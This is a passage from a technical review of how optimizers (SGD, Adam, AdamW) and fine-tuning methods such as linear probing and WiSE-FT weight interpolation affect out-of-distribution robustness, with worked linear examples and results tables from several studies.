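
Adam's 69.64% is higher than any score in the first study, including the best of 588 trials with Nesterov momentum. This favours Adam somewhat, but BERT is also larger than DistilBERT. The published numbers can't settle the conflict. That would require testing both optimizers on one model, with the same selection rule and a search that extends well below 0.00001 for Adam and well above 0.01 for SGD.

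### Is any of this effective robustness?

Naganuma and colleagues did not fit a baseline for effective robustness. But any baseline predicts the same OOD accuracy for two models with equal ID accuracy, so a difference in their OOD accuracy is a difference in effective robustness. This holds only approximately for models in the same bin, because their ID accuracies are only roughly equal.

How much this matters depends on the dataset. Naganuma and colleagues describe three patterns:

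- **Increasing returns.** The last few points of ID accuracy bring large gains in OOD accuracy. They saw this on PACS and the other DomainBed datasets with domain shifts, except DomainNet.
- **Linear returns.** OOD accuracy rises steadily with ID accuracy, as on DomainNet.
- **Diminishing returns.** OOD accuracy levels off while ID accuracy keeps rising, as on CivilComments.

The probit transform that straightened the plots of Miller and colleagues did not always straighten these.

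Comparing optimizers within a bin of ID accuracy can be very misleading when there are increasing returns. Suppose OOD accuracy rises from 70% to 85% as ID accuracy rises from 94% to 97%. If one optimizer's models average 1 point less ID accuracy within the bin, they will average 5 points less OOD accuracy without being any less robust. This could explain much of the 7.7-point gap in the top PACS bin. The PACS runs from the comparison with SAM are better evidence, because SGD and Adam had almost identical ID accuracy in those runs. Their 3.1-point gap would count as effective robustness, but its size is uncertain given the separate test with three seeds.

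On CivilComments, small differences in ID accuracy can't explain a 21-point gap in OOD accuracy, because OOD accuracy barely depends on ID accuracy there. So the networks in this study differ in effective robustness, even if poor tuning caused the difference. The decision threshold may explain part of the gap. If toxic comments are rare, a network that seldom labels comments toxic can classify most comments correctly and still misclassify most toxic comments about some group. Adjusting each network's threshold on validation data would show how much of the gap remains.

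The Backgrounds Challenge provides the cleanest evidence for SGD. Both optimizers reached the same highest in-distribution accuracy, and the out-of-distribution gap was well above the spread. All networks were trained from scratch, so pretraining can't have favoured either optimizer.

### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a pretrained network on a new task. Developers can update every weight, or use linear probing, which trains only a new last layer (the head). Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two on ten distribution shifts. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on the new task's own data (85% versus 83%) but less accurate after the shift (59% versus 66%).

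Their explanation starts from a linear network $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ is the head. For one training example with squared error, the gradient for the features is:

$$\nabla_B = 2\,(f(x)-y)\,v\,x^\top$$

This gradient never changes how $B$ maps directions perpendicular to all the training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features along directions in the training data but not along the perpendicular ones. The head then adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

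A network with two inputs and one feature is enough to show the effect. Let $f(x) = v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$ and let the correct output be $x_1+x_2$. Pretraining has already found the ideal feature, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the network only needs $v = 1$. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always zero. With very small steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ stays constant during full fine-tuning, which determines where it ends:

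| Method | $v$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning from $v=0$ | 0.79 | 1.27 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Full fine-tuning from $v=2$ | 1.82 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1.82 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four solutions fit the training data, but full fine-tuning from a poor head gives wrong outputs on (0, 1). A lower learning rate doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes tiny steps. Stopping early doesn't help either, since $v$ never passes through 1 on the way. Starting from a good head helps because it leaves little error to distort the features.

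In the experiments with deep networks, linear probing followed by full fine-tuning was about 1 point better than full fine-tuning alone on ID data and 10 points better on OOD data. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less. However, full fine-tuning can beat linear probing alone on OOD data when the pretrained features are poor or the shift is small, as on CIFAR-10.1.

Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had reported a related pattern, that pretrained models lose effective robustness as fine-tuning proceeds. The CLIP models of Andriushchenko and colleagues also fit this pattern, since they lost robustness at higher learning rates.

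### SGD and AdamW in fine-tuning

Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, fine-tuned seven pretrained networks on five datasets with shifts. They gave each optimizer its own range of six learning rates, trained for equally many passes, and selected models by ID accuracy. The table shows averages over the datasets for SGD with momentum, AdamW, and SGD with the first layer or layers frozen:

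| Pretrained network | ID, SGD / AdamW / frozen | OOD, SGD / AdamW / frozen |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 90.0% / 92.1% / 92.1% | 67.9% / 76.0% / 75.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 89.7% / 93.7% / 93.7% | 66.8% / 82.2% / 83.0% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 90.6% / 91.1% / 90.8% | 75.8% / 75.6% / 77.0% |
| ViT-B/16, self-supervised (DINO) | 89.1% / 90.3% / 89.6% | 68.2% / 70.7% / 71.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network | 91.6% / 92.2% / 92.0% | 77.3% / 79.5% / 79.4% |
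| ResNet-50 | 89.8% / 89.9% / 89.9% | 73.1% / 73.6% / 74.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 90.9% / 90.9% / 90.8% | 74.6% / 74.5% / 75.6% |

AdamW has a large lead over SGD in OOD accuracy on the CLIP models, smaller leads on DINO and ConvNeXt, and essentially none on the other three networks. Some of the CLIP lead comes from SGD training badly. On DomainNet, the smaller CLIP model reached an ID accuracy of 88.8% ± 7.1 with SGD and 95.0% ± 0.1 with AdamW (90% confidence intervals). Without DomainNet, AdamW's average OOD lead on this model falls from 8.1 to 6.1 points.

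On the tumour dataset Camelyon17, SGD and AdamW had nearly equal ID accuracy, which makes their OOD accuracies easier to compare. With the smaller CLIP model, ID accuracy was 99.4% for SGD and 99.5% for AdamW, while OOD accuracy was 86.8% and 95.7%. On a probit line with a slope of 1, that ID difference would predict an OOD gap of about 1.3 points, but the observed gap was 8.9. With the supervised vision transformer, ID accuracy was again 99.4% and 99.5%, but SGD did better on OOD data, with 92.6% accuracy compared with 87.9% for AdamW.

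Kumar, Shen and colleagues trace SGD's weakness to the first layer, which turns image patches into vectors. In the networks where SGD did badly, this layer had much larger gradients than the other layers (about five times larger in the smaller CLIP model). Since SGD uses one learning rate for all weights, it either changes the first layer too much or the rest too little. AdamW removes this imbalance by rescaling each weight's update.

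Several tests on the smaller CLIP model support this. The first layer holds under 1% of the weights, but dividing its learning rate by five raised SGD's OOD accuracy from 67.9% to 75.0%, and freezing it raised accuracy to 75.9%. Freezing the layer under AdamW did not improve OOD accuracy. Removing momentum or adding weight decay hardly changed SGD's average accuracy, so neither explains the gap.

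This explanation overlaps with the one based on feature distortion. When Kumar, Shen and colleagues trained the head first, SGD reached 75.0% and AdamW 75.7%, so most of the gap between the optimizers disappeared. A developer who trains the head first or freezes the first layer may therefore gain little from switching optimizers.

The large gradients seem to come from pretraining. Kumar, Shen and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet architecture with SGD and with AdamW. Only the AdamW version had unusually large first-layer gradients, and it lost OOD accuracy when they fine-tuned it with SGD. So the best optimizer for fine-tuning depends partly on the one used for pretraining. DomainBed's ResNet-50 normally starts from ImageNet weights trained with SGD, which may have helped SGD in the comparison by Naganuma and colleagues.

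Which optimizer does better also depends on how close the fine-tuning data is to the pretraining data. On Living-17, whose animal photos come from ImageNet, a ConvNeXt model reached 94.0% OOD accuracy with SGD and 90.3% with AdamW.

### Interpolating between old and new weights

A developer can also undo part of the fine-tuning afterwards. Wortsman and colleagues (2022) proposed WiSE-FT, which averages the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta_{\text{ft}}$. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which applies the method to fashion search, writes it as:

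$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}}$$

According to *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025), this gave CLIP a favourable trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The final model is no slower, because it is still a single network.

A linear model shows why averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights can work better than using either set alone. Suppose the correct weights are (1, 1), the pretrained ones are (0.6, 1) and the fine-tuned ones are (1, 0.6). The first weight matters for the new task and the second for shifted data. The average is (0.8, 0.8), which reduces the largest error in each weight from 0.4 to 0.2 and the squared error from 0.16 to 0.04. Averaging therefore keeps three quarters of fine-tuning's improvement on the new task and removes three quarters of the error it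 added on shifted data. In a deep network, this works only if the loss stays low between the two sets of weights, which is more likely when fine-tuning has not moved the weights far.

Recent studies have tested the idea outside image classification, with mixed results. For language models, *OPDArena* (2026) finds that moving back towards the original weights can recover OOD accuracy while keeping much of the gain on the trained task. After supervised fine-tuning, the best mixtures lay between the original and trained weights. After reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, they lay beyond the trained weights ($\alpha > 1$), and OOD accuracy held up over a wider range of $\alpha$. The training method therefore affects whether moving back towards the original weights helps, and the learning rate can shift the best mixture.

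*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports a less favourable case with reward models, which score answers by how well they match human preferences. An $\alpha$ of 0.75 helped partly in one setting, but smaller values substantially hurt performance on both source and target data. Early stopping and smaller updates didn't solve the problem either. In speech recognition, *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) describes interpolation as a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. The project had earlier averaged two fine-tuned models, which doesn't bring the weights back towards the original.

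Other methods protect the pretrained features during training. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) lists several, including FLYP, which fine-tunes with a loss like the one used in pretraining, and CAR-FT, which constrains fine-tuning with the original model's predictions about an image's context.

Choosing $\alpha$ raises the problem of oracle selection again. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* picks it on the evaluation benchmarks and argues that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. *Losing the name before the box* (2026), a study of object detectors, avoids the problem by choosing the mixture on five combinations of network and dataset and testing it on a sixth. With an average accuracy loss of at most one point, the chosen mixture was about a quarter of the way back to the pretrained weights every time. It always improved detection of objects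 outside the fine-tuning vocabulary, and the gain was within 0.25 points of what the best choice in hindsight would have given. On one dataset, restoring the normalization layers' stored statistics helped more than restoring the weights, so averaging only the weights may miss much of the benefit.
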